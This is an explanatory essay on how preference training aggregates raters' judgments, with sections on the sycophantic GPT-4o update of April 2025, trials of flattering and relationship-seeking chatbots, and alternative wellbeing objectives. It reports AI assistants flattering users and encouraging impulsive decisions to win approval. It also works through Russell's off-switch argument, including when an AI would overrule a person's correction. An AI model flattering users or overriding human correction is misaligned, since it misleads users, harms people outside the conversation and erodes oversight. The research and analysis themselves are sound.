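No company has deployed an AI that maximizes average happiness. The closest large-scale case is preference training, in which developers train an AI assistant on people's judgments of which of its answers is better. Like the average-happiness objective, this method combines many people's responses into one number and uses an optimizer to raise it.

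People who rate an AI's answers judge a single answer, usually soon after reading it, rather than how their lives are going. Many of the people an answer affects never rate it. If Ben asks an assistant how to handle an argument with Chloe, Ben can give the answer a thumbs-up, but nobody asks Chloe to rate it. Developers also don't rely on approval alone. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also considers whether answers are correct, safe and in line with its published rules for how models should behave.

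Assistants are therefore evidence of what happens when developers use people's quick responses as a proxy for what is good for them, not of what would happen if an AI maximized everyone's happiness.

### From comparisons to a reward

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research on how preference training combines people's judgments. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text and from examples of good answers. They then take four steps:

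1. They have the model write several answers to the same prompt.
2. They show raters two answers at a time and record which one each rater prefers.
3. They train a second model, the reward model, to give every answer a score that predicts these choices.
4. They train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that connects scores with choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

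1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A is one point ahead and 88% if A is two points ahead. Training applies the formula in reverse, so if 73% of raters prefer A, the reward model learns to score A about one point higher than B.

This makes sense if everyone would ideally agree and the other 27% made mistakes. If the 27% really want something different, the one-point gap describes neither group. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) says that the reward model then represents a "mythical user".

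The fourth step can make the model almost always write what only a small majority of raters prefer. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, which gives A a lead of 0.2 points, and the original model wrote A and B equally often. With a penalty weight of 1, the trained model writes A 55% of the time, the same as the share of raters who prefer it. With a weight of 0.1, it writes A 88% of the time, and with a weight of 0.05, it does so 98% of the time.

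### Borda scores

With unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score, the learned rewards rank answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. The Borda count ranks candidates in an election the same way.

Suppose Dev asks whether he should keep looking after his father at home, and the model can give a blunt, balanced or vague answer. Of 100 raters, 51 rank the answers, from best to worst, as blunt, balanced, vague, and the other 49 rank them as balanced, vague, blunt.

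| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to balanced | Preferred to vague | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| Balanced | 49% | | 100% | 74.5% |
| Vague | 49% | 0% | | 24.5% |

The balanced answer gets the highest reward, although a majority prefer the blunt one. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda scores favour widely acceptable answers over divisive ones. If the 49 raters strongly dislike the blunt answer and the 51 only slightly prefer it, the balanced answer also gives the highest average benefit. But if the 51 would gain a lot from the blunt answer and the 49 hardly mind it, the blunt answer is better on average. The reward is the same in both cases because the raters rank the answers the same way.

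The order also depends on which answers the raters see. If less than 2% of those answers are vague, the balanced answer gets little credit for beating the vague one, and the blunt answer comes out ahead. Language models can skew the mix because they often write many near-copies of the same answer, and each one counts as a separate answer in the comparisons. Researchers can correct for this by giving crowded groups of answers less weight, but someone has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

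Real reward models can't set each answer's score separately, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. So even when every rater prefers one answer to another, a reward model can give the preferred answer the lower score. Researchers have proved that this can happen in simplified models, but not that it happens often.

### What comparisons leave out

Suppose raters split evenly between two answers. They might all be indifferent, or half of them might love the first answer and hate the second while the other half feel the opposite. If each person makes only one comparison, the data look the same in both cases.

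This is a problem for any objective that depends on how benefits are spread. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits ranks the first answer higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. A developer who has only one comparison from each person can't tell that the second answer divides people.

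Asking each person for two comparisons can solve this under certain assumptions about how preferences vary. Researchers can also record how long people take to choose, which gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

### How much average benefit can be lost

Comparisons also can't always reveal which answer has the highest average benefit, even though maximizing the average doesn't depend on how benefits are spread. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a ratio called distortion:

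distortion = (highest average benefit any model could achieve) / (average benefit of the trained model)

A distortion of 1 means training loses nothing, and a distortion of 5 means users get a fifth of the benefit they could have had. The researchers look for the worst case over all populations. They score each person's benefit from an answer from 0 to 1 and assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people pick the answer that is better for them.

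Suppose β is 10 and an assistant can give many answers. One of them, answer A, is worth 1 to about 32% of users and nothing to everyone else. Every other answer is worth 0.1 to the remaining 68% and nothing to the first group. The average benefit is about 0.32 for answer A and about 0.07 for each of the others.

The first group almost always picks A, but the second picks it 27% of the time. Overall, A wins about half its comparisons. The other answers also win half their comparisons against each other, because nobody has a preference between them. A developer who gets one comparison from each user therefore sees an even split everywhere and can find A only by luck. Picking another answer loses more than three-quarters of the available benefit.

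The information disappears because large benefits have too little effect on people's choices for their size. A benefit of 0.1 raises the chance that someone picks an answer from 50% to 73%. A benefit ten times as large raises it from 50% to nearly 100%, only about twice the increase.

Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

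A method called Nash learning achieves this guarantee. Standard preference training does worse, but its distortion is at most the square of this number if developers don't penalize drift.

| β | Chance of picking an answer that is 0.1 better | Worst case for Nash learning | Upper limit for standard training without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.0 | 25 |

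The upper limit may be too pessimistic, but when β is large, standard training's worst case is at least about twice as bad as Nash learning's.

Keeping the model close to its original behaviour makes standard training's worst case much worse, because the worst case then grows exponentially with β. In the researchers' example, raters nearly always see A and B alongside a third answer, C, so the scores of A and B depend mainly on how often each beats C. The finished model, however, can hardly ever write C. With β at 10, B can get a higher score than A even if only one user in 5,000 wants B, and everyone else finds B worthless and A worth 0.1. The model then writes B, and the average benefit is about 1/500 of what it would be if the model wrote A. The example is deliberately extreme, since it requires C to come up more than 20,000 times as often as A or B.

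These figures are all worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate the distortion of any real assistant. They show that collecting more comparisons of the same kind can't guarantee a high average, because the loss remains even with unlimited data.

### Nash learning

Nash learning trains a model on comparisons between answers, without scoring each answer separately. Developers treat training as a game in which two versions of the model answer the same prompt, and the version whose answer people prefer wins. They aim to find a version that wins at least half the time against any opponent.

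If one answer beats every other answer in a majority vote, the model always gives that answer. In Dev's case this is the blunt answer, which beats each alternative 51 to 49. If the majorities form a circle, the model varies its answers. Given the three housemates' circular votes on the city, the country and the coast, it would recommend each place a third of the time.

Nash learning has the best possible worst case, but standard training sometimes does better. If 49% of raters can't stand the blunt answer, standard training chooses the balanced one, which gives a higher average. Like a majority vote, Nash learning would choose to allow the loud street party despite the neighbour's migraine.

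### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Even a perfect method for combining people's approval would have a problem if people approve of things that don't help them. One example is sycophancy, in which an AI assistant agrees with users or flatters them without good reason.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

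OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small share of users, who seemed to like it. The automated tests also looked good, though none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

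This is a small real case of the selection model, in which choosing whatever scores highest favours options whose scores are too high. The evidence is one company's account of its own mistake, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company noticed the problem within days because the flattery was obvious. A model that agreed with people slightly too often would be harder to notice.

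### Flattery and other people

An assistant that flatters its user can also harm people who aren't part of the conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict.

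Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title describes two of these experiments in detail. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds, after being randomly assigned to a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions, or one that didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, those with the sycophantic version rated themselves about 1.0 point more in the right. They were also about 0.5 points (10%) less willing to make amends, for example by apologizing. In the other, 804 different people read about an invented conflict and a single AI response, and the effects were larger, at about 2.1 and 1.3 points.

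In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would therefore reward the version that left people less willing to apologize. This failure comes partly from asking only the user, since the friend who never gets the apology doesn't rate the answers. An AI that maximized average happiness across everyone would have to count the friend's disappointment too.

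The experiments measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not whether they apologized or how they felt a month later. They also compared a flattering AI with one that withheld its endorsement, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from pushback.

Developers can reduce sycophancy in models. Stanford (2026) reports that the researchers have done this by modifying models, and that even telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical.

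### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. The neutral version let them separate the effects of flattery from those of pushback. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics in which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

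People found the sycophantic chatbot more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, and felt better after talking to it. But by the end of the study, emotional wellbeing did not differ between the three styles of chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot also had no detectable effect, compared with the neutral one, on how well people felt understood by other humans.

The sycophantic chatbot did seem to affect how people saw their social lives. Those who used it rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. The difference is small, at 0.2 standard deviations. They spent just as much time with other people. They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family for personal advice, by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale.

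The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, the lower satisfaction could partly reflect rescaling, with people grading the same conversations more strictly, or people could really be enjoying those conversations less. Social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome in the study, so another trial needs to confirm the result.

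In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose which one they wanted to continue with. Most of them (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

The other 45.4% preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them. If people's pairwise comparisons split roughly the same way, preference training with a weak penalty could still give nearly everybody the flattering one.

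### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

An assistant can also win approval by acting like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this by adjusting the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model. They could make it more or less "relationship-seeking" by degrees, from cold and formal to joking, expressing feelings and claiming to have had experiences of its own.

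The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the model and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned the topic of conversation, either personal and emotional matters or UK politics. After each conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100.

In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had warmed to the cold versions. The versions did not clearly differ in helpfulness at any stage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from short interactions, like those developers use in training, overestimate how much people will like a relationship-seeking model in the long run.

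Immediately after a conversation, the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than the cold versions, but this advantage also faded. After a month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and social connections, was 0.04 and could be due to chance. People who had discussed personal topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who had discussed politics.

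Participants' attachment grew while their enjoyment faded. People with relationship-seeking versions felt 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and were about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. The researchers compare this pattern to addiction, in which wanting something separates from liking it. Among all participants, 23% became more attached to their chatbot while enjoying it less. For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this group.

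The comparison with addiction is suggestive but inexact. Feeling sad about losing a daily conversation partner isn't the same as craving one, and people can become more attached to a spouse as the early excitement fades. But people felt less understood by the chatbots as the month went on, which we wouldn't expect in a deepening friendship.

People liked moderately relationship-seeking versions of the AI best and reacted against the most extreme one. A developer who followed these ratings would stop well short of the extreme, but near the point where people's attachment was strongest.

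### Advice that people follow

Much of what people want from an assistant is practical help. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 2,302 people in the UK to test whether such help improves wellbeing. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. A control group spent the same time talking to it about hobbies and interests.

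Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the AI's advice. In the control group, 60% had followed some suggestion about their hobbies. Even when the researchers rated the stakes as highest, people followed the advice in more than 60% of cases.

The researchers combined several questionnaires into one wellbeing score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, perhaps because thinking about problems is less pleasant than thinking about hobbies. At the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero.

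People who followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed suggestions about hobbies. People who acted on suggestions may have been more motivated to change their lives. Giving the AI personal information about users raised their wellbeing at the follow-up by 0.05 compared with advice that didn't use it, but not above the hobby group's level.

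Both groups talked to an AI, so the trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none. A single session may also be too little to change anyone's life, and career advice, good or bad, could take years to have an effect. But the result shows that people's willingness to follow an assistant's advice is poor evidence that the advice improves their wellbeing.

### Trials that found benefits

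The most encouraging results come from an app built to improve wellbeing. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested Flourish, whose chatbot talks to users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or paying someone a compliment. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to either the app or a waiting list.

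After six weeks, students with the app reported 0.33 standard deviations more positive emotion. Their loneliness fell faster than the control group's, and their sense of belonging rose. A broader measure of flourishing, which includes meaning and relationships, stayed the same among students with the app but fell slightly in the control group during the term. The app had no detectable effect on negative emotions, depression, anxiety or stress.

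Students used Flourish on about 3.5 days a week, although the researchers had asked for only two, and loneliness fell, so an assistant can be popular and do some good. Loneliness may have fallen because Flourish also encourages people to spend time with others, not just with the chatbot.

Students on a waiting list know they are missing out, and those with the app may expect to feel better, so the benefit might have been smaller against a tougher comparison like Luettgau and colleagues' hobby group. Most of the differences in how the two groups changed over time were only just statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.05. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third owns shares in it, though those who recruited the students and collected the data had no such ties.

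Other studies found benefits of a different kind. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked answers from language models higher on effectiveness and warmth than the most popular human answers on Reddit. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) describes a trial in which 400 Americans talked to GPT-4.1, half of them in a conversation built around Socratic questions designed to make people more aware that they could be wrong. These studies measured the quality of advice and people's attitudes instead of wellbeing, but they suggest that language models can do more than flatter.

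More trials with a group that uses no AI would help. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, found relatively little research on how chatbots affect people's mental health and flourishing, and noted that one randomized trial lacked such a group. Ibrahim and colleagues included such a group, but mainly compared the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one.

### Approval now and wellbeing later

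In these trials, people's approval of a chatbot was a weak predictor of their later wellbeing. People preferred the warmer or more flattering chatbot, but a few weeks later their emotional wellbeing was about the same as that of people who used a less appealing one. Sycophancy had social downsides, but none of the trials found that the more appealing style made users much unhappier.

The moments of pleasure count too, as a hedonist could point out, but they don't add up to much. If the 2.5-point improvement in mood after a conversation lasted for an hour of a 16-hour waking day, it would raise the day's average by less than 0.2 points out of 100.

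The trials also can't rule out effects that would matter to an AI maximizing average happiness. The interval in Kirk and colleagues' trial includes effects of up to 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. Life satisfaction has a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a change of the same relative size would be 0.1 points per person. Over a year, that would be worth £1,300 per person at the Treasury's price for a WELLBY. For an assistant with 500 million users, even a tenth of this would be a benefit or harm worth £65 billion a year.

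The position paper *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues for offering users an assistant trained on direct measures of their long-term wellbeing instead of their approval. It also explains why developers train on approval. A rating arrives immediately and applies to a particular answer, but if someone is happier six months later, it is hard to tell which of several hundred answers helped, or whether any did.

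Part of the difficulty is sample size. To detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions of an assistant, a company would need about 6,300 people using each version. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily do this for two finished models, but not for every pair of answers it compares during training.

The trials don't show how a model trained on long-term wellbeing would behave, because none of them trained one. The researchers changed a chatbot's style and then asked people how they were. Their questionnaires could reveal the weakness of approval partly because no chatbot had been trained to raise people's scores on them. A company that trained its assistant on the same questionnaires would need another way to check whether its users were better off.

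## Alternatives to maximizing one happiness score

Designers could have an AI score several parts of a person's life separately instead of measuring only mood. For example, a daily pill might lift someone's mood while he gradually stops seeing his friends. A mood score wouldn't count that loss against the pill, but a separate score for friendships would fall.

The simplest alternative is a dashboard, which reports each measure of happiness separately. As Da Costa points out, a dashboard doesn't show how different problems overlap. If 20% of people are ill and 20% are lonely, they could be the same people or different ones. An AI with only a dashboard also can't choose between an action that reduces illness and one that reduces loneliness, so designers usually combine the measures.

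### Return on flourishing

Ruan and colleagues score six dimensions of what they call flourishing: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They combine these into

F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

The weights ω₁ to ω₆ add up to 1 and stand for a society's priorities. When adding up flourishing across people, a second set of weights can give some people's flourishing extra importance. If a project costs C, its return on flourishing is

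RoF = (F afterwards − F before) / C

One proposed objective for AI systems is R = αΠ + βF, where Π is profit, engagement or output, and α and β are the weights on Π and F. Its proponents expect β to approach 1 if AI makes goods abundant.

F is a weighted average, so a big enough gain in one dimension can outweigh any loss in another. To prevent this, Ruan and colleagues add rules outside the formula. An organization should normally approve or expand an AI project only if:

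- its return on flourishing is positive, compared with what would have happened without it;
- no important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance;
- no group that it substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss;
- the result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods;
- it does at least as well as the feasible alternatives.

In one example, an imaginary company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. By ordinary business standards, the project is a success. Under rules that also protect workers' wellbeing, the company has to redesign it, for instance by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the gains through higher pay.

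The rules protect against losses but do little about cheap ways of changing people. Suppose the pill raises Dev's emotional wellbeing by 3 points for £300 a year and leaves the other five dimensions unchanged, while a carer for his father raises all six dimensions by 3 points for £30,000. With equal weights, the pill adds 0.5 to F and the carer adds 3, but the pill's return per pound is about 17 times as high. The pill also breaks none of the rules unless someone has set a threshold that Dev's other scores fail to meet.

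Ruan and colleagues propose their measure "not as a ready-made universal reward function" but as an aid to decisions, and nobody has yet tested it in a field trial. This caution doesn't fit well with their formula for R, which gives an AI a single number to maximize. Most of the protection comes from the rules, which an AI that maximized R alone wouldn't follow.

### The geometric mean

Designers can also build some protection for low scores into the formula, for example by using the geometric mean, which is the kth root of the product of k scores. If Dev scores 9 for mood, 9 for health and 1 for friendships, his ordinary average is 19/3, or 6.3, but his geometric mean is the cube root of 81, or 4.3. Raising his mood to 10 would lift the geometric mean only to 4.5, while raising his friendships to 2 would lift it to 5.5. An AI maximizing the geometric mean would therefore work on his friendships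 first.

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of 1,229 questions about seven areas of life. Some questions have correct answers. Others ask for advice, and language models playing experts in each area grade the replies. The benchmark combines the scores for the seven areas using the geometric mean, to keep strength in one area from hiding weakness in another.

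The geometric mean penalizes low scores less than they suggest. OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models they tested, scored 72 overall despite scoring only 43 for faith and spirituality. The ordinary average of its seven scores is 73, so the geometric mean lowered its overall score by less than two points. The penalty becomes severe only when a score is close to zero, and even then high scores elsewhere can make up for it. For example, scores of 9, 9 and 1 have a higher geometric mean than scores of 4, 4 and 4.

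The choice of areas made a bigger difference. Six of the seven come from the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele, who treats five as good in themselves and financial stability as a support for them. He considers religious community a route to flourishing, not one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as the seventh, partly because surveys by the Barna Group, which studies faith and culture, link it to flourishing. Without the faith area, o3 would have scored 78.

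The benchmark also grades only what models write, so it doesn't measure how their users' lives go. It can show that a model gives poor advice about friendship, but not whether people who follow good advice end up with more friends.

### Weights from people's own choices

Designers could get the weights from the people whose wellbeing they want to measure, instead of choosing the weights themselves. *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) lists 136 aspects of wellbeing taken from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. The researchers asked more than 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of imaginary options that differed in a few of these aspects. One option might offer slightly better health, for example, and the other slightly more freedom. Because the researchers varied the aspects at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's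 choices.

The resulting index approximates a change in a person's wellbeing as

m₁Δw₁ + m₂Δw₂ + … + mₖΔwₖ

Here Δw₁ is the change in the first aspect and m₁ is how much one more point of it matters to the person. Suppose Dev's choices show that he would give up 2 points of happiness for 1 point of closeness to his family. If moving his father into a care home would raise Dev's happiness by 4 points and lower his closeness to his family by 3, the index changes by 4 − (2 × 3) = −2, so the AI leaves his father at home.

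Happiness, life satisfaction and health had some of the largest weights in the survey. Some less commonly measured aspects mattered at least as much, including the wellbeing of people's families, financial and physical security, morality and freedom of choice. A larger follow-up, *What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), collected over a million such choices from 3,358 people. Brookdale, an Israeli research institute, used a similar survey of 1,032 people to set the weights for its wellbeing index.

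With this method, experts no longer decide what matters, though someone still has to write the list. It also largely assumes that wellbeing consists in satisfying preferences, which a hedonist would reject. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that hypothetical choices can be biased towards what sounds respectable, but suggest that the preferences people would like to have may be a better guide to their wellbeing than the ones they act on.

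The main difficulty for an optimizer is that the weights describe small changes. Knowing how much a hungry person wants a sandwich doesn't help much in predicting how much they would want a tenth one. A powerful AI would make large changes, and for those the index can rank only some outcomes against each other. An AI that kept using the original weights would keep raising whichever aspects were heavily weighted and easy to increase, long after people had enough of them.

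The index also covers only one person at a time. Benjamin and colleagues offer no new way to combine different people's results, so designers still need to decide how many of Dev's points equal one of Ana's. People also gave more weight to political rights and compassion for the poor when they voted on policies for the whole country, so designers would have to decide which set of weights an AI should use.

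### A wellbeing mode that users choose

An assistant that serves one user at a time can avoid comparing people, because it needs to know only whether that user's life is getting better or worse by the user's own standards. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer such an assistant as a mode for personal matters, which users would have to switch on. Ordinary assistants would stay as they are for tasks like coding.

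A user would choose the AI's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the coach objects to something, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user can overrule it or change its role.

Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking an AI assistant for reassurance about a romantic partner's mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeating it every few days for two months may keep the person from facing what is happening. A rater who sees one answer at a time has no reason to give any of them a low rating.

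The researchers suggest several ways to train against this. The easiest is to reward features of an answer that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's point of view, once studies confirm the link. Developers could also train a model to predict from the first part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest is to ask people weeks later whether they regret what they did, and to favour the kinds of conversation that led to less regret.

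Critics worry about privacy, because to learn how a decision turned out, a company must contact the person later and keep some record of what they discussed. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that companies already train on engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone checking how. That criticism of current practice is fair, but it doesn't show that the new data would be safe. A few thousand volunteers would be enough to compare two finished assistants, but a company that trained on long-term outcomes would be tempted to collect data from everybody.

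The other charge is paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. The reply to this charge is stronger, because a person who asks for a coach has asked for some resistance. Anderson and colleagues concede that consent doesn't fully solve the problem, since a company can steer people through default settings and the names it gives the modes. Being able to leave a mode also protects people less if the mode changes what they want. For example, Dev could switch off an assistant that had got him hooked on a phone game, but by then he might not want to.

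This approach works only for decisions that mainly affect the user. If Ben and Chloe want the same promotion, one of them will lose even if both have excellent coaches. Anderson and colleagues would add limits on harm to other people, but someone has to decide where those limits lie, and the limits don't determine who should get a kidney.

### Positive alignment

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that most safety work focuses on what AI systems should avoid, and that developers should also build systems that help people flourish on terms users set. They distinguish "consented guidance", where a user authorizes an AI to help them live up to their own goals, from a system in which experts impose goals they have chosen. They also extend the idea of consent from individual users to communities.

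Under one proposal, AI companies would supply adaptable models, and other organizations would supply the values. A parent might buy a homeschooling package from an educational charity, and an online community could set its own rules for the AI agents that operate there. People who disliked one set of values could switch to another.

Laukkonen and colleagues think flourishing is too varied to turn into a single reward, and that any central attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". The second claim is too strong. The UK Treasury's wellbeing measure, the WELLBY, is in a sense a central definition, and it has led to neither, because officials can weigh it against other considerations. The claim is more plausible for a powerful AI that acts on one definition everywhere.

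A market in values doesn't give everyone a choice, since parents choose the homeschooling package for their children. Communities also affect each other, so they need some shared rules, and Laukkonen and colleagues would base these on values that leave room for liberty and disagreement. They admit that this isn't neutral, since some cultures reject such values. They also leave open when an AI may resist a user's wishes for the sake of the user's long-term good.

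Their proposal raises the privacy problem again, and more seriously. They want assistants to remember a user's goals and values over long periods, so that the assistants can put a long-term project ahead of a passing impulse. This memory would help Dev finish his novel, but it would also be an unusually complete record of his weaknesses, which would be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell him something.

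### An AI that is unsure what people want

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed building machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Such a machine has a reason to accept correction, because a person who tries to stop it probably has information that the machine lacks.

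Suppose an AI thinks that moving Dev's father into a care home is equally likely to make Dev 6 points better off or 4 points worse off. If Dev knows which it is, the AI's options look like this:

| What the AI does | Expected gain for Dev |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Moves his father without asking | 1 |
| Asks Dev and does what he says | 3 |

Asking is best because Dev will say no exactly when the move would hurt him. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others published a general version of this argument, in which the person can switch the machine off. An AI that was certain of its happiness score would gain nothing by asking.

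The argument weakens if people make mistakes. If Dev gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 3 − 5e, so the AI should ignore him once he is wrong more than 40% of the time. This threshold falls as the AI learns. If the AI becomes 90% sure that the move would help, acting without asking is worth 5 and asking is worth 5.4 − 5.8e, so it should overrule anyone who is wrong more than about 7% of the time.

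This is fine if the AI's confidence is justified. But an AI can only choose among the possibilities it considers. If its designers only let it consider whether Dev cares about his mood or his life satisfaction, it could become very confident in one of them and never discover how much he cares about his father's comfort. It would then stop deferring to him while it still needed his correction.

Making an AI uncertain about what people want also doesn't settle conflicts between them. Even if Ana, Ben and Chloe told the AI everything about what they want, it would still need a rate for converting Chloe's points into Ana's before it could choose between the city and the country. It would also need a rule for whom to obey if Ana told it to stop and Ben told it to carry on.

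Russell discusses this problem at length and is sympathetic to counting everyone's preferences equally, but he also shows why that could be awkward for a product. A household robot that gave everyone's preferences equal weight might refuse to make its owner's dinner because people in Somalia needed its help more urgently. A robot that served only its owner would stay, but it might also help her cheat her neighbours.

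### Norms instead of an aggregate

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that each AI system should follow standards that suit its role, as a doctor or a referee does, instead of aiming for the total satisfaction of one person or of humanity. Under this approach, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should help its user without harming others. When a choice is hard, the assistant should help the user understand the options instead of trying to optimize their life.

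They argue that preference training already works more like this than its name suggests. Raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than say what they want for themselves. Someone might enjoy an AI that reproduces copyrighted stories and still judge that it shouldn't reproduce them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also have practical objections to aggregation. It may be impossible for any computer to work out what billions of people want and then plan a whole economy around it. AI companies must satisfy investors and governments, so they have little reason to build a machine equally benevolent to everybody. If somebody did build one, it would concentrate enormous power and would probably end up following its creators' values. Recent progress in AI makes the first objection less certain, since nobody knows how well much more capable systems could plan, but it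 doesn't weaken the worry about power.

The standards should come from negotiation among the people they affect. This is a form of contractualism, the view that rules are justified if people could agree to them on fair terms, or if nobody could reasonably reject them. Laukkonen and colleagues draw on similar work by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, who argued in 2025 that principles for AI should come from fair procedures that include the people affected.

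Developers have tried, on a small scale, asking the public to help set the rules for AI models. Laukkonen and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand people to help write principles for a language model. The model trained on those principles showed less social bias than before and performed equally well on other tests. OpenAI also surveyed more than a thousand people and changed parts of its published rules for its models where the public disagreed with them. But the company decided which views to adopt, and it turned down some requests, including one for custom political content, because it thought they were too risky.

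Agreed rules could block many plans that a happiness maximizer would rate highly. A right not to have your brain altered without consent rules out secretly drugging people, however much that would raise average happiness. An AI can respect that right without measuring anyone's happiness. It only needs to recognize consent, which can be difficult but is usually easier than calculating everyone's wellbeing.

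### Whether agreed terms avoid trade-offs

A utilitarian can reply that rules also contain trade-offs, and only make them harder to see. Lowering a speed limit from 30 to 20 miles an hour saves lives but makes trips longer. A limit of 5 would save even more lives, but hardly anyone wants it. Whoever picks the limit has decided, at least roughly, how much extra travel time is worth accepting to reduce the risk. A rule against harming people also requires a decision about how much risk to accept, because almost everything an AI does carries some small chance of harm. The utilitarian would prefer to make the trade-off explicit and choose the rule that does the most good.

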